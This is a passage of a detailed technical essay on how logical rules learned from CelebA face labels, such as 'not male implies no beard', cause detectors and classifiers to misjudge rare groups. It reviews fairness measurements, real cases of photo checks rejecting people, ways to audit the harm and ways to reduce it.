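Some rules that seem only rude individually have absurd consequences when combined. If everyone who smiles is attractive and nobody with a big nose is attractive, then nobody with a big nose smiles. By the same reasoning, no young person is chubby. Under another rule, lipstick and heavy make-up imply each other, but CelebA has 17,325 more faces with lipstick than with heavy make-up, so at least that many faces break the rule.

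The defence partly worked. With the default weight of 0.2, the share of patched images that the classifier labelled "moustache" fell from 98.8% to 68.1%. With a weight of 2 it fell to 9.4%, but accuracy across all attributes was 63.2%, compared with 77.6% at a weight of 0.1. With a shorter list of rules, mainly about facial hair and gender, accuracy fell less over the same range of weights, from 78.2% to 73.1%. The longer list also produced a larger penalty, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the worst rules. Each result comes from a single random seed. A classifier that had stopped recognising moustaches altogether would also resist the attack, and accuracy averaged over forty attributes would not reveal this.

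Becerra Merodio warns in his discussion that rules based on correlations may reinforce the dataset's biases, and one copy of the rule list includes a comment that the attractiveness rules reflect those biases. The thesis's section on responsible research covers reproducibility, malicious use and his use of AI tools, but not bias. He did publish every rule, which is more disclosure than most classifiers come with.

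### Correcting the output

A rule can also be applied after a classifier makes its prediction. *Constraints-Guided Diffusion Reasoner for Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2025) distinguishes methods that change the loss from methods that add a layer to bring the output closer to satisfying the rules. A simple version of such a layer removes the forbidden combinations and rescales the probabilities of the rest so that they add up to 1.

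Suppose a classifier gives a bearded woman a 90% probability of being not male and a 95% probability of having a beard, and treats the two as independent. The rule forbids the correct combination, "not male with a beard", which has a probability of 85.5%. Deleting it leaves 14.5% across the other three combinations, most of it on "male with a beard". Rescaling these to total 100% raises the probability that she is male from 10% to 69%, so the correction reverses an answer that was right.

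FH37K includes a milder correction called label compensation, which, for example, picks the most likely beard area if none passes the threshold. On the 603,910 web photographs, this cut the ordinary classifier's failures from 40.9% to 1.8%, though predictions with forbidden combinations rose from 6,001 to 11,134. The rules don't include gender, so the program never changes anyone's gender to make a beard acceptable. SQRL makes corrections during use by changing the network itself, so a rule about one group could alter the network's answers for others.

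Image generators can behave as if they had a rule that women don't have beards, even when nobody has written one. In *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026) trained an image editor on CelebA and used it to add beards to pictures of women. A separate classifier detected a beard in 1.3% of the results, compared with 74.8% for an older editor. They acknowledge that this reflects the statistical bias of the training data, but they present it as an advantage because the older editor's beards looked pasted on. That is a fair complaint, but returning the picture almost unchanged is a strange way to fix it. Because the editor learned this behavior from data, a developer could not remove it by deleting a rule from the code.

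### Who could notice

The same beard rule has different effects depending on where a developer puts it:

| Use of the rule | What happens to a bearded woman | How someone could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Run-time check, as in Kirchheim and Ortmeier's detector | Her outlier score rises and the system may flag her photograph | The flag is visible, and the system can name the broken rule |
| Training penalty, as in semantic loss and LogicNet | The classifier becomes more likely to call her male or beardless | Only by testing it on correctly labelled photographs of bearded women |
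| Output correction | The program replaces a correct description with a wrong one | By comparing the answers before and after, if someone stores both |
| Label cleaning, as in CelebA-logic | She becomes a man or beardless in the data, or disappears from it | By comparing the new labels with the old ones and looking at the pictures |

The run-time check is the only one of the four that can shut her out directly, and the easiest to discover, provided the classifiers describe her correctly. If the system refuses her photograph, she may learn that something went wrong. The other three produce an ordinary-looking answer, which she may never see if the classifier is sorting pictures for someone else's study.

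Label cleaning can also hide the effects of the rules' other uses. A developer could not use CelebA-logic's test labels to measure how often the 2025 detector flags bearded women, because those labels mark every bearded face as male.

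## Which groups get rejected: the measurements

Nobody appears to have published false flag rates by gender, age or any other group for a detector that learned its rules from face labels. Kirchheim and Ortmeier report only averages over their 50,000 test faces. The earlier estimate that such a detector would flag about 27% of bearded women, compared with 14% of faces overall, is therefore still based on calculation rather than measurement.

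Researchers have measured how unevenly other outlier detectors treat groups of faces, patients and simulated people. Those studies give an idea of how large the gaps can be and what causes them, but hardly any of the detectors tested use rules.

### Anomaly detectors on CelebA

*Foundations for Unfairness in Anomaly Detection* (Livanos and Davidson, 2024) reports the closest measurements. Livanos and Davidson trained two common types of anomaly detector on 50,000 CelebA images and on about 13,000 images from Labeled Faces in the Wild. An autoencoder compresses each image into a short code and rebuilds it, and the outlier score is the error in the rebuilt image. Deep SVDD trains a network to map the training images close to a single point, and the outlier score is an image's distance from that point. Neither uses attribute labels in training.

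For each attribute, they divided the flag rate among faces that have it by the flag rate among faces that lack it. If the result was below 1, they turned the fraction upside down. A ratio of 2 therefore means that the detector flags one side twice as often as the other, without showing which side. Of the 222 ratios (111 attributes and two detectors), more than 70% were below 1.2. Fewer than 2% of the groups fared badly with both detectors and both datasets. Two of the attributes that matter for the face rules had very uneven results:

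| Attribute | CelebA, autoencoder | CelebA, SVDD | Labeled Faces in the Wild, autoencoder | Labeled Faces in the Wild, SVDD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beard | 3.24 | 1.27 | 1.06 | 1.09 |
| Grey hair | 1.05 | 2.45 | 1.03 | 1.20 |

The same group can thus do well with one detector and badly with another trained on the same pictures. The average ratio was 1.4 on CelebA and 1.13 on Labeled Faces in the Wild. Livanos and Davidson suggest that CelebA's concentration on entertainers narrows the range of faces a detector classifies as normal. With the autoencoder, the ratio on CelebA was about 2 for Young but only 1.12 for Male.

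Livanos and Davidson write that the autoencoder flagged bearded faces over three times as often as others, but this is hard to reconcile with their finding that it flagged men only 1.12 times as often as women. About 42% of the faces in their sample are labelled male and 17% have a beard, and nearly all the bearded faces are male. If the autoencoder flagged bearded faces 3.2 times as often as beardless ones, it must have flagged beardless men about a fifth as often as women to produce the ratio of 1.12. The two ratios are easier to reconcile if it flagged *beardless* faces more often. Each ratio is a median of five training runs, so they need not agree exactly, but the beard result needs checking before anyone relies on it.

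Even if the result is right, it is about men, because the sample would contain about 8,400 bearded faces and only about 34 of them would lack the label male.

*Towards Fair Deep Anomaly Detection* (2020) had already found that deep SVDD flags CelebA's groups unevenly. Livanos and Davidson reproduce a figure from that paper in which the most abnormal examples are 20 men and 12 women, and the most normal are 11 men and 21 women. They describe the anomalies as overwhelmingly male and people of colour. Since 42% of the images are labelled male, a random sample of 32 faces would include about 13 men on average. Twenty is a noticeable excess, though "overwhelmingly male" is a strong way to put it.

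### A group missing from the training data

In *Positive Difference Distribution for Image Outlier Detection*, Schmier, Koethe and Straehle (2022) trained detectors on the CelebA faces with one gender label and counted all the others as outliers. They wanted to compare detectors, so they treated a high AUROC as a success. Their own method's AUROC was 85.3%, averaged over the two choices of training gender.

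The same numbers measure how often a detector gives higher outlier scores to people from a group missing from its training data. One method in the comparison had an AUROC of 88.2% when trained only on men, meaning a randomly chosen woman got a higher outlier score than a randomly chosen man 88% of the time. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flags 5% of men would flag about half of all women. When trained only on women, the method had an AUROC of 80.3%, so the effect was somewhat weaker for men.

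Many combinations of attributes never appear in CelebA, although no real dataset of faces leaves out half the population. This experiment gives some idea of what can happen to people with those missing combinations, but a missing combination is a smaller change than a missing gender.

### Combinations of groups

Many of the face rules concern combinations of attributes, and a detector can treat men and grey-haired people fairly overall while treating grey-haired men badly. Davidson and Ravi (2025), in *Searching for Unfairness in Algorithms’ Outputs*, looked for such cases in a version of deep SVDD designed to be fair. This version maps images close to one point and is also meant to remove information about group membership from its features.

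Davidson and Ravi ran it on 50,000 CelebA images and searched for combinations of two or three attributes that were too rare among either the flagged or the normal images. They called a subgroup unfairly treated if its representation was more than 20% from the ideal. In a second test, they weighted each flagged image by how much scrutiny it would get, from one unit for the least unusual tenth to ten units for the most unusual. The share of subgroups that failed was:

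| Test | Ordinary SVDD | Fair SVDD |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs, by count | 39% | 48% |
| Triples, by count | 49% | 64% |
| Pairs, weighted by scrutiny | 37% | 59% |
| Triples, weighted by scrutiny | 53% | 78% |

The fair version did worse on all four tests, even though it looked fair for each attribute separately. The most extreme pairs included Black men and Asian men. This result is hard to interpret because the paper treats race as a CelebA annotation, and CelebA has no race attribute.

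The percentages also overstate how many subgroups a detector treats badly, because small groups often fail by chance. If a detector flags 5% of all faces, it should flag an average of 1.7 people in a subgroup of 34. Only a result of exactly two is within 20% of that average, so a fair detector would fail the test about 73% of the time. Some of the other failures are groups that the detector flags too rarely. Chance affects both versions of SVDD in the same way, so the increase from one to the other is more informative than either percentage.

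The measure that made the fair version look good for single attributes has the opposite weakness. It compares members with non-members among the flagged images and among the normal ones, and uses the lower of the two ratios. If a group makes up 1% of the data, and the detector flags 15% of its members but only 5% of faces overall, the group is overrepresented among the flagged images, so the lower ratio is the one among the normal images. That ratio is only about 11% below the ideal, so the group passes despite a threefold difference in false flags.

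### Whether rarity is the cause

Rarity is only one cause of uneven flagging, and not always the main one, even though a rule learner penalises rare combinations by design. Livanos and Davidson compared four possible explanations for their ratios: the group is hard to compress, its pictures have varied backgrounds or accessories, its labels are unreliable, or it is rare. All four correlated with unfairness, difficulty of compression most strongly and rarity least.

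They also built a model that picks whichever of the four explanations fits each attribute best. Such a model fits almost any data well, so they repeated the process on 10,000 invented datasets with similar correlations. The model never fit the invented data better than the real data for the autoencoder, and did so only five times for SVDD. This supports the idea that the causes differ from group to group, but it doesn't show what changing one of them would do.

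Ding, Xi and Akoglu (2024), in *Outlier Detection Bias Busted*, did change them, using simulated people. They created two groups of 1,000, each described by fifteen numbers, and made 5% or 10% of each group true outliers. Five of the numbers indicated which group a person belonged to, five indicated whether the person was an outlier, and five were irrelevant. They then damaged the data for the second group in one of four ways and ran four detectors:

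- Local outlier factor compares how crowded the space is around a point with how crowded it is around the point's neighbours.
- Isolation forest makes random cuts through the data and gives high scores to points that a few cuts can separate from the rest.
- DeepAE is an autoencoder.
- FairOD is an autoencoder with extra terms that push the groups' flag rates together.

The threshold always flagged as many people as there were true outliers. The paper gives its results mainly as graphs, so the table shows directions, not rates:

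| Change to the second group | Local outlier factor | Isolation forest | DeepAE | FairOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 80% of its members removed | More false flags in the *first* group | Many more false flags in the second | More false flags in the second | Little difference |
| Noisier measurements | More false flags in the second | More false flags in the second | Worse for the second | Worse for the second |
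| Some members take on features of the first group | Far more false flags in the second | Slightly more | More | More |

(The first row describes outliers that form a cluster, and the second describes scattered ones. When the outliers formed a cluster, noise made little difference.)

In the remaining test, they removed only the second group's true outliers. All four detectors then had lower precision for that group, meaning that a larger share of the people flagged were legitimate. Some of this drop is unavoidable, because a group with fewer true outliers has fewer people to flag correctly.

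The first row shows that being rare does not always hurt a group. Local outlier factor compares people with their own neighbours, so thinning out a group made its outliers stand out less. Isolation forest and the autoencoder compare everyone with the whole dataset, and they flagged the smaller group more often. A Markov logic network resembles them in this respect, since its weights depend on how common a combination of attributes is among all the training images.

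The third change was meant to imitate people who hide which group they belong to, perhaps for fear of discrimination. It splits the group into small clusters that resemble the first group in some ways and the second in others. Ding and colleagues point out that this pattern also occurs without any hiding, in any group with varied subgroups. A bearded person in lipstick similarly combines features that don't normally appear together in a dataset. FairOD worked well when the groups differed in size but did badly with this change.

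### Balanced chest X-rays

Training on equal numbers from each group would solve the problem if rarity were its only cause. Meissen, Breuer and colleagues (2024) tested this in *(Predictable) performance bias in unsupervised anomaly detection*, using three public collections of chest X-rays. They trained 1,560 detectors only on images without disease, varying each group's share from 0% to 100% while keeping the total number of images fixed. The test sets were always balanced.

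The performance measure was a variant of AUROC for subgroups. At each threshold, it combines the share of diseased images caught across the whole test set with the false flag rate for one group. A group's result is low if the detector flags many of its healthy members at thresholds shared by all groups. Ordinary AUROC, calculated separately for each group, did not reveal this pattern because it compares a group's healthy members only with that group's own patients. If a detector raises all of a group's scores by the same amount, the group's ordinary AUROC doesn't change, but more of its healthy members are falsely flagged.

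Balanced training left large gaps by sex and age. On the CXR14 collection, scores were 0.71 for men and 0.60 for women. On MIMIC-CXR, they were 0.73 for patients up to 31 years old and 0.63 for those 61 or over. Balanced training left no significant gap between Black and White patients with the main detector. The training mix that came closest to equal results for men and women was 70% women on CheXpert, 80% on MIMIC-CXR and 100% on CXR14. Meissen and colleagues suggest that some groups may be harder for a detector to represent, but they also mention errors in the disease labels, which software extracted from radiologists' reports.

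The gaps were larger for some combinations of age and sex. In a test whose training data reflected the hospital's own patients, the difference between men and women was 0.042 among the young and 0.085 among the old, and older women did worst.

Performance for a group rose in a nearly straight line with its share of the training data. To predict the result for any mix, one can measure the two extremes and interpolate:

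score at share p = score at 0% + p × (score at 100% − score at 0%)

The prediction was off by about 0.006 or less on average. If a similar relationship held for faces, which nobody has tested, small additions to a dataset would help little. Increasing a group's share from CelebA's 0.07% to 1% would move that group's result only about 1% of the way from the worst to the best.

### Gender as a shortcut

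A detector can also misjudge people because its underlying classifier has learned to use gender as a clue to something else. Ming, Yin and Li (2022), in *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained a classifier on CelebA to tell grey hair from other hair. In the training images, 82.9% of the grey-haired people were labelled male, compared with 17.1% of the others. They then tested it on bald men, whom they counted as outliers because bald people have no hair colour.

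The classifier labelled 86.5% of the bald men as grey-haired, presumably because it had learned to associate grey hair with men. At a threshold that accepted 95% of the legitimate faces, the detector also accepted 71% of the bald men. It accepted only 6 to 19% of images from three collections without faces, such as pictures of house numbers. (Ming and colleagues call this figure FPR95, using the other definition of the term.)

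Changing the detector did not solve the problem. The Mahalanobis method, which Kirchheim and Ortmeier use in their best combination, accepted 2% of the non-face images but 79% of the bald men. In a similar experiment with birds, a stronger link between the type of bird and the background made detection worse even for unrelated pictures. The detector accepted 20% of the images from one collection of scenes when there was no link and 57% when the link was strong.

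These results measure how often a detector misses outliers, not how often it rejects legitimate people. The benchmark also treats bald men as outliers, so a detector that did better on it would reject more of them. That makes sense for a program that only needs to name hair colours, but anyone who used the benchmark to choose a detector for identity checks would be favouring detectors that wrongly reject people for being bald.

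### Declining to answer

In selective classification, a classifier gives no output when its confidence is low. A common version abstains when the probability of the most likely class is too low. The simplest outlier detector uses the same probability, so abstaining on an input and flagging it as an outlier can be the same decision.

Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested whether letting a classifier abstain helps the groups on which it makes the most mistakes. They used five datasets of images and text. In CelebA, the task was to predict hair colour, and the groups were combinations of hair colour and gender. As the classifier abstained more, its average accuracy on the remaining cases rose on all five datasets, but on CelebA its accuracy fell for the group it classified least accurately.

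Abstaining on low-confidence cases lowers a classifier's accuracy on a group when it assigns higher confidence to its mistakes than to its correct answers. Suppose it classifies 60 of the 100 people in a group correctly, then abstains on the 50 with the lowest confidence scores. If 35 of those 50 answers were correct, only 25 of the other 50 are correct, and accuracy drops from 60% to 50%.

On three of the other datasets, accuracy for the worst-served group sometimes rose and sometimes fell as the classifier abstained more. It rose consistently only on the fifth, a collection of sentence pairs, and more slowly than for the other groups. Abstaining on half the cases there raised it from 65% to 75%, while the next-worst group went from 77% to 95%. Jones and colleagues also calculated that the worst-served groups would have done substantially better if the same numbers of correct and incorrect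 answers had been spread over the groups at random. When they used a training method that made accuracy similar across groups from the start, abstention helped every group.

The same problem could affect bearded women whom a classifier confidently labels male, because a system that sends only uncertain cases to a person for checking would not send theirs. The hair-colour experiments do not measure how often this happens with beards, but they show that it can happen on CelebA with a standard network.

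### Real faces that systems reject

More recent evidence about false flags comes from deepfake detectors, whose false positives are real faces labeled fake. *FYC* (2026) cites a finding by Trinh and Liu that one detector's false-positive rate was nearly twice as high for female faces, and another finding that accuracy can differ by more than 40% across combinations of groups. *Toward Calibrated, Fair, and accurate Deepfake Detection* (2026) describes similar gaps between racial groups and notes that the training images are overwhelmingly of White people. A detector may therefore learn to treat a person's appearance as evidence of fakery, even though nobody wrote such a rule.

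Four widely reported cases come from systems in everyday use. None is known to involve a learned rule about face attributes, and the operators have published little about how their systems work.

In December 2016, Reuters reported that New Zealand's online passport service had rejected a photograph of a man of Asian descent with the message that his eyes were closed, although they were open. He satisfied the explicit rule that a person's eyes be open, but the software wrongly classified his as closed, so a better rule would not have helped him.

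Of the four, only the United Kingdom's passport photo checker has rates by group. In October 2020, BBC News submitted photographs of more than 1,000 politicians from around the world. The checker rated the picture poor quality for 22% of dark-skinned women, 14% of light-skinned women, 15% of dark-skinned men and 9% of light-skinned men. The written requirements for passport photographs do not mention skin colour or gender. The gap probably came from how the software judged things such as the outline of a face or an open mouth, but the exact cause is not public.

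CNBC reported in 2018 that Uber had suspended transgender drivers after its security check failed to match their selfies with the photographs on file. Such a check compares two pictures and needs no rule about gender. The failures probably came from a learned measure of similarity, since a person's face, hair and make-up can change a great deal during a transition. An old photograph could cause the same problem for someone who has lost weight or had surgery.

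People with facial differences have reported similar trouble. In October 2025, *WIRED* reported that a system kept rejecting the new driving-licence photographs of a Connecticut woman with Freeman-Sheldon syndrome, a genetic condition that affects the facial muscles. The cause is unknown. The software may have failed to detect a face, or it may have detected one and rejected it because of its proportions. The second explanation would be closer to the outlier detectors in this field, but a news report isn't enough to establish which is correct.

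### Counting false flags by group and by rule

An operator can measure the harm directly with a simple count:

false flag rate of a group = legitimate images of the group with D(x) ≥ τ / all legitimate images of the group

The threshold τ must be the one in use, and the same for everybody. A rate measured at the threshold that catches 95% of a benchmark's outliers is useful for comparing detectors, but a passport office may use a quite different threshold. *FairReL* (2026), another study of deepfake detectors, follows much the same principle. It sets one threshold at which the detector catches 90% of the fakes in validation data, then compares the groups' false-positive rates at that threshold.

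An auditor can measure how much one rule contributes by scoring each image again as if it satisfied that rule, leaving everything else unchanged. With the illustrative weights used earlier, a bearded woman's rule score is −6.4, and the combined detector flags 27% of photographs like hers. If the beard rule counted as satisfied, her score would be −11.7 and the rate would be 15%, so the rule accounts for about 12 of the 27 percentage points. Under hard rules, a person who breaks two rules stays flagged if the auditor counts only one as satisfied, so the auditor should also test rules in pairs.

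The same people may fail repeatedly, because the rule penalizes a woman's beard in every picture she takes, even if a better photograph improves the second detector's score. If 27% of attempts failed at random instead, only about 2% of people would fail three times in a row (0.27³ ≈ 0.02). Operators should therefore also report how many people in each group never get through.

The main difficulty is finding enough images. A test set of 50,000 CelebA images should contain about 34 with a beard and without the label male (139 × 50,000 / 202,599). If a detector flagged half of them, the 95% margin of error would be

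1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 34) = 0.17

or 17 percentage points, so the true rate could be anywhere from 33% to 67%. That is imprecise, but it would be enough to show that the rate is well above an average of 14%. If the detector flagged 27% of them, the range would be about 12 to 42%, which includes the average. Detecting a difference between 14% and 27% with a four-in-five chance of success would take about 70 independent images. Finding no false flags at all would not prove the group safe either, since the true rate could still be as high as about 9%.

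| Independent images in the group | Margin of error at a measured rate of 50% |
|---|---|
| 17 | 24 points |
| 34 | 17 points |
| 139 | 8 points |
| 400 | 5 points |
| 1,000 | 3 points |

If a manual check showed that half of the 34 labels were wrong, the first row would apply. An auditor could reach 139 by training the detector several times on different parts of CelebA, so that each image is in the test set once.

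These margins assume that the images are independent, but CelebA contains multiple photographs of the same people. Suppose the 34 images show only five women, and the correlation between flags for the same woman is 0.5. The images then carry about as much information as nine independent ones, and the margin grows from 17 points to about 33. A measured rate of 50% would barely rule out the average of 14%. An audit therefore needs to include more women, because extra photographs of the same ones add little information.

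## Ways to reduce the harm

An operator who finds that a detector flags bearded women too often can change the rules, the search that selects them, the training of the classifiers, the data, the threshold, or what happens after a flag. Changing the rules is quickest, and the 2025 detector's developers present this option as an advantage of their method.

### Reading and editing the rules

In their impact statement, Kirchheim and Ortmeier argue that biases are "more apparent" when the rules are explicit than when they are hidden in a network's weights. They add that a person can adjust a rule's weight by hand. (They also argue that weights adapt to exceptions, but that helps only large groups.)

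The paper's five rules are a fair test of this argument. Anyone who reads "not male implies no beard" can see the problem, and the impact statement notes it. The statement doesn't mention "everyone is young", which is false for 330 times as many CelebA images. The two rules about grey hair are misleading. "Heavy make-up implies grey hair" looks like a penalty for made-up people without grey hair, but its weight is probably negative. Readers can't tell because the paper doesn't print the weights. A useful list of rules would give each rule's weight, the number of legitimate images that break it, and how often the detector flags those images.

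Editing the list can also go wrong. Suppose a developer deletes the gender rule and refits the other four to CelebA's labels. A bearded woman without lipstick then breaks no rule, as intended. But the weight of "lipstick implies no beard" rises from 6.6 to about 7.2, because no remaining rule makes beards improbable. The total weight of the rules also falls from 11.7 to 6.8, and a young bearded man in lipstick satisfies rules that contribute only 1.0 to that total.

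In the detector that multiplies the rule score by a second score, a person's share of the total determines their false flag rate. If the developer resets the threshold to flag 14% of faces, as before, the rate for the bearded man in lipstick rises from 27% to about 97%.

Deleting both beard rules is worse. The remaining weights sum to almost zero, so a young man without make-up gets a rule score of about zero whatever his photograph looks like. Among young people, the detector would rank nearly every face without make-up as more suspicious than nearly every face with make-up.

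The developer can easily repair the first case by adding a rule that nobody can break, such as "has a beard or has no beard", with a weight of 4.9. This brings the total weight back to 11.7 and puts the bearded man in lipstick at 29%, close to where he started. These weights are illustrative, but the results show why a developer should recheck every group after an edit, not only the group that prompted it.

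The developer could also drop the rules and use the Mahalanobis detector alone. This would add about 1,800 false flags on the 50,000 test faces. It would spare about three of the 34 bearded women, if the detector treats them like everyone else. The rules are worth keeping if the goal is fewer false flags overall, but a developer who compares groups might still drop them.

*Neurosymbolic Architectures for Algorithmic Fairness* (Kestel and Kern, 2025), a review of methods that combine neural networks with logic, describes a similar remedy for systems that decide using only a learned list of rules, in which a person or another model deletes the biased rules. The review calls this "fairness through explainability" and notes that one such system, NeuRules, is competitive on two datasets common in fairness research. But competitive accuracy does not show that people can spot the rules that need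 deleting, and in the face example they missed one that affects a quarter of the dataset.

### Changing the search

The greedy search accepts the beard rule because 139 images barely affect the average. A developer can make the search care about them by adding a penalty for the group that fares worst:

maximise AUROC − λ × (number of rules) − μ × (highest false flag rate of any group)

Here μ sets how much AUROC the developer will give up to protect the worst-off group. Suppose the beard rule would add 0.02 to AUROC and raise the highest group rate from 15% to 27%. With λ = 0.01, the search keeps the rule only if 0.02 is greater than 0.01 + 0.12μ, so it keeps the rule at μ = 0.05 and rejects it at μ = 0.1. The calculation does not include the group's size.

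The group's small size makes its rate hard to measure. Only about two of the validation faces would break the beard rule, and with two faces the measured rate can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. A penalty on the highest group rate would therefore respond mostly to chance results in tiny groups. Moving all 139 images into the validation set would help, but the training set would then have no exceptions to keep the rule's weight down. The developer would have to divide the images between the two sets and repeat the search with different divisions.

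One way to choose which groups to check, without demographic labels, is to treat the legitimate images that break a given candidate rule as a group. This would have drawn attention to the rule "everyone is young", which about 590 of the validation faces break, enough for a precise estimate. It would not reveal harm to people whom the classifiers wrongly label as following the rule.

Research on discriminatory rules is older than the face detectors. In 2008, Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini proposed a measure called extended lift for rules mined from records such as loan decisions. It compares the confidence of a rule with and without the protected group:

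extended lift = confidence(group and context → decision) / confidence(context → decision)

With "has a beard" as the context and a flag as the decision, the earlier estimates are that 27% of bearded women and about 15% of all bearded people are flagged, so the extended lift is 1.8. An analyst would reject any rule whose extended lift exceeds a chosen limit. Pedreschi and colleagues also considered indirect discrimination, in which a rule does not mention the group but uses something closely related to it, such as a neighbourhood. "Lipstick implies no beard" is one such rule.

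FairCORELS, a program by Aïvodji and colleagues, searches for a short, accurate list of if-then rules whose unfairness stays below a set limit. For the face detector, this would mean replacing the penalty with a condition that no group's false flag rate may exceed, say, 20%. Under a penalty, a large enough gain in AUROC can still outweigh harm to a small group. A limit prevents that trade-off, but there may be no useful set of rules that meets it. Neither method was designed for outlier detection, and both still need enough images from each group.

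### Writing fairness into the training

Developers can also write fairness requirements as logical statements and train a classifier to satisfy them. Logic Tensor Networks (LTNs) give each statement a degree of truth between 0 and 1. A neural network computes the degrees for predictions such as "this person will repay the loan", and training makes the statements, taken together, as true as possible. For a statement about "every person", LTNs take a kind of average of the degrees of truth over the data.

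Greco, Alberici and colleagues, in *Declarative Encoding of Fairness in Logic Tensor Networks*, used a single statement to equalise the rates of positive predictions in two groups:

(every privileged person gets a positive prediction) ↔ (every unprivileged person gets a positive prediction)

The statement would be useless in ordinary logic, because it is true as soon as each group contains one person with a negative prediction. With averages and degrees of truth, it pushes the groups' rates closer together. The table compares training with and without the statement. A ratio of 1 means equal rates.

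| Dataset and prediction | Accuracy | Ratio of the groups' positive rates |
|---|---|---|
| Adult, income over $50,000 | 80.5% → 82.3% | 0.362 → 0.949 |
| COMPAS, reoffending | 63.1% → 64.3% | 0.805 → 0.957 |
| German, credit risk | 67.5% → 69.9% | 0.907 → 0.966 |

The starting ratios are the same as those the paper gives for the datasets' own labels, so they may not describe the classifier trained without the statement. The final ratios are close to 1 either way. The results also depended on how the program interpreted "if … then". All the versions Greco and colleagues tried could equalise the rates, but only the Gödel implication did so without a noticeable loss of accuracy.

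A rule meant to protect a small group needs more careful wording. For example, the statement "if a face is a bearded woman's, the detector does not flag it" is automatically true for everyone else. If its degree of truth is averaged over all 202,599 CelebA images, the result is at least 0.9993 even when the detector flags all 139 bearded women. Treating them better would then improve the training objective by almost nothing.

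Heilmann, Manganini and colleagues (2025), in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Counterfactual Fairness*, avoid this by writing a separate fairness statement for each subgroup. They want each person to get the same prediction they would have got with a different gender or race. Another model estimates what else would have been different, such as the person's test scores. On the Adult data, one general statement cut the average squared difference between the two predictions from 0.160 to 0.065, but it worsened results for women in the smallest ethnic category, "other". Separate statements mostly prevented this and lowered the average to 0.055. Accuracy was 78.2% with no fairness statement, 75.8% with the general one and 81.2% with the separate ones.

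For faces, this method would need pictures of the same person with a different apparent gender. The counterpart of a bearded man is a bearded woman, but the image editor that Oueslati and colleagues trained on CelebA almost always failed to add a beard to a picture of a woman. The model that generates these pictures would need to not have learned the assumption that the training is meant to remove.

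Logic does not seem to produce fairer classifiers than an ordinary penalty. Kestel and Kern trained a network to predict who has public health insurance, then fine-tuned it with either an LTN statement or a conventional loss term with the same aim. The gap between the groups' positive rates fell from 13.0 points to 8.8 with the LTN statement and 9.1 with the conventional term, and the accuracies were 79.2% and 79.4% respectively. They see the advantage of logic as convenience, because a person can add or remove a constraint without working out new mathematics. LTNs cannot guarantee that the finished classifier satisfies a statement. Logical neural networks are designed to give that guarantee, but Kestel and Kern know of no one who has used them to reduce bias.

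### Describing how the labels went wrong

In *ProbLog4Fairness* (Adriaensen, Van Praet and colleagues, 2025), the developer describes the errors in the data, instead of the desired predictions, by writing a short program in ProbLog, a language for logical rules with probabilities. For example, the program might specify that a loan officer wrongly rejects 10% of the applicants from a poor neighbourhood who could repay. During training, the classifier predicts the true answer, the program converts it into the label that a biased person would have given, and the system compares that with the label in the data. After training, the developer can discard the program and use the classifier alone.

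For beards, let b be the classifier's probability that a face has one, m the share of real beards that annotators missed, and f the share of beardless faces they labelled bearded. Then

probability that the label is "beard" = b(1 − m) + (1 − b)f

The values of m and f can differ by gender. Suppose annotators missed half the beards on women and wrongly added one to 0.1% of beardless women. If the classifier is 90% sure that a woman has a beard and her label is "no beard", ordinary training gives it a penalty of −ln(0.1), or 2.3. With the program, the expected probability of a "beard" label is 0.45, so the penalty for disagreeing with this doubtful label falls to −ln(0.55), or 0.6.

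Adriaensen and colleagues tested this on data about 856 students whose exam results are known. In an earlier study, researchers had primed annotators so that their predictions of who would pass were biased against boys. When trained on those predictions, the method matched the real results better than other bias-reduction methods, though not as well as a model trained on the real results. When the team scored the methods against the biased predictions instead, the other methods appeared better. A developer who evaluates a fairer beard classifier against CelebA's original labels could be misled in the same way.

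They also used CelebA's Mouth Slightly Open attribute, because Wu and colleagues had already corrected its labels. Training on the corrected labels improved the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by about 10%. The program recovered part of that gain from the uncorrected labels. It worked best when it allowed for three attributes associated with labelling errors (Smiling, Blurry and High Cheekbones), and less well with only one of them. They did not test gender or beards.

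The developer has to estimate the error rates. Moderately wrong values did little harm in simulations, and Adriaensen and colleagues calculate that 184 correctly labelled examples are enough to estimate a rate to within ten percentage points with 95% confidence. But estimating how often annotators missed women's beards would take 184 confirmed pictures of bearded women, and CelebA has at most 139 labelled that way. If annotators wrongly added beards to about 0.1% of pictures of beardless women, measuring that rate to within half its value would take about 15,000 such pictures.

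### Removing the gender attribute

A developer can also forbid rules about gender. Kirchheim and Ortmeier's search lets developers restrict the form of candidate rules, and leaving Male out of the fourteen attributes would remove only 54 of the 392 logically distinct candidates. Wu and colleagues' facial-hair rules show that a set of rules can be consistent without including gender.

This helps some people immediately. Only about 90 CelebA images break "lipstick implies no beard", so at least 49 of the 139 bearded faces not labelled male would no longer break either beard rule. Up to two thirds of the 139 could still break the lipstick rule, which acts as a proxy for gender because lipstick closely tracks the gender label. A new search might also find replacement rules, such as "heavy make-up implies no beard". A developer who wants to remove the effect of gender must look for these proxy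 rules as well as rules that mention "male".

Networks can still use information about gender after the attribute is removed from the rules. One comparison method in Adriaensen and colleagues' experiments left out the sensitive variable. This works best when nothing else in the data depends on the group, which they could arrange in simulated records. In a photograph, however, hair, make-up and jaw shape all carry information about gender. In *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025) tested CLIP, a widely used model that matches images with text, and found that it often misgendered people whose hairstyle did not fit the stereotype, such as men with long hair.

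In *Inference-Time Rule Eraser*, Zhang and Sang (2024) propose subtracting a learned association from a trained classifier's output. The developer needs access to the classifier's outputs and a small set of images labeled with both the target attribute and the group. A second network uses these to learn how the group alone affects the answer, expressed as p(answer | group). The system then subtracts the logarithm of this probability from the classifier's score for each answer. They report better results than some methods that retrain the classifier.

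The subtraction overcorrects for beards. Its result would be right if half the people in each group had beards, but only about one in 850 of the CelebA faces not labelled male has one. The correction therefore multiplies the odds of a beard on such a face by about 850. If a classifier gives a bearded woman a 30% chance of having a beard, the correction raises it to 99.7%, and she is classified correctly. But if the classifier gives a woman with a faint shadow on her jaw a 1% chance, the correction raises that to 90%. Any starting value above about 0.12% would become a "yes", so a detector that still used the beard rule would flag far more women.

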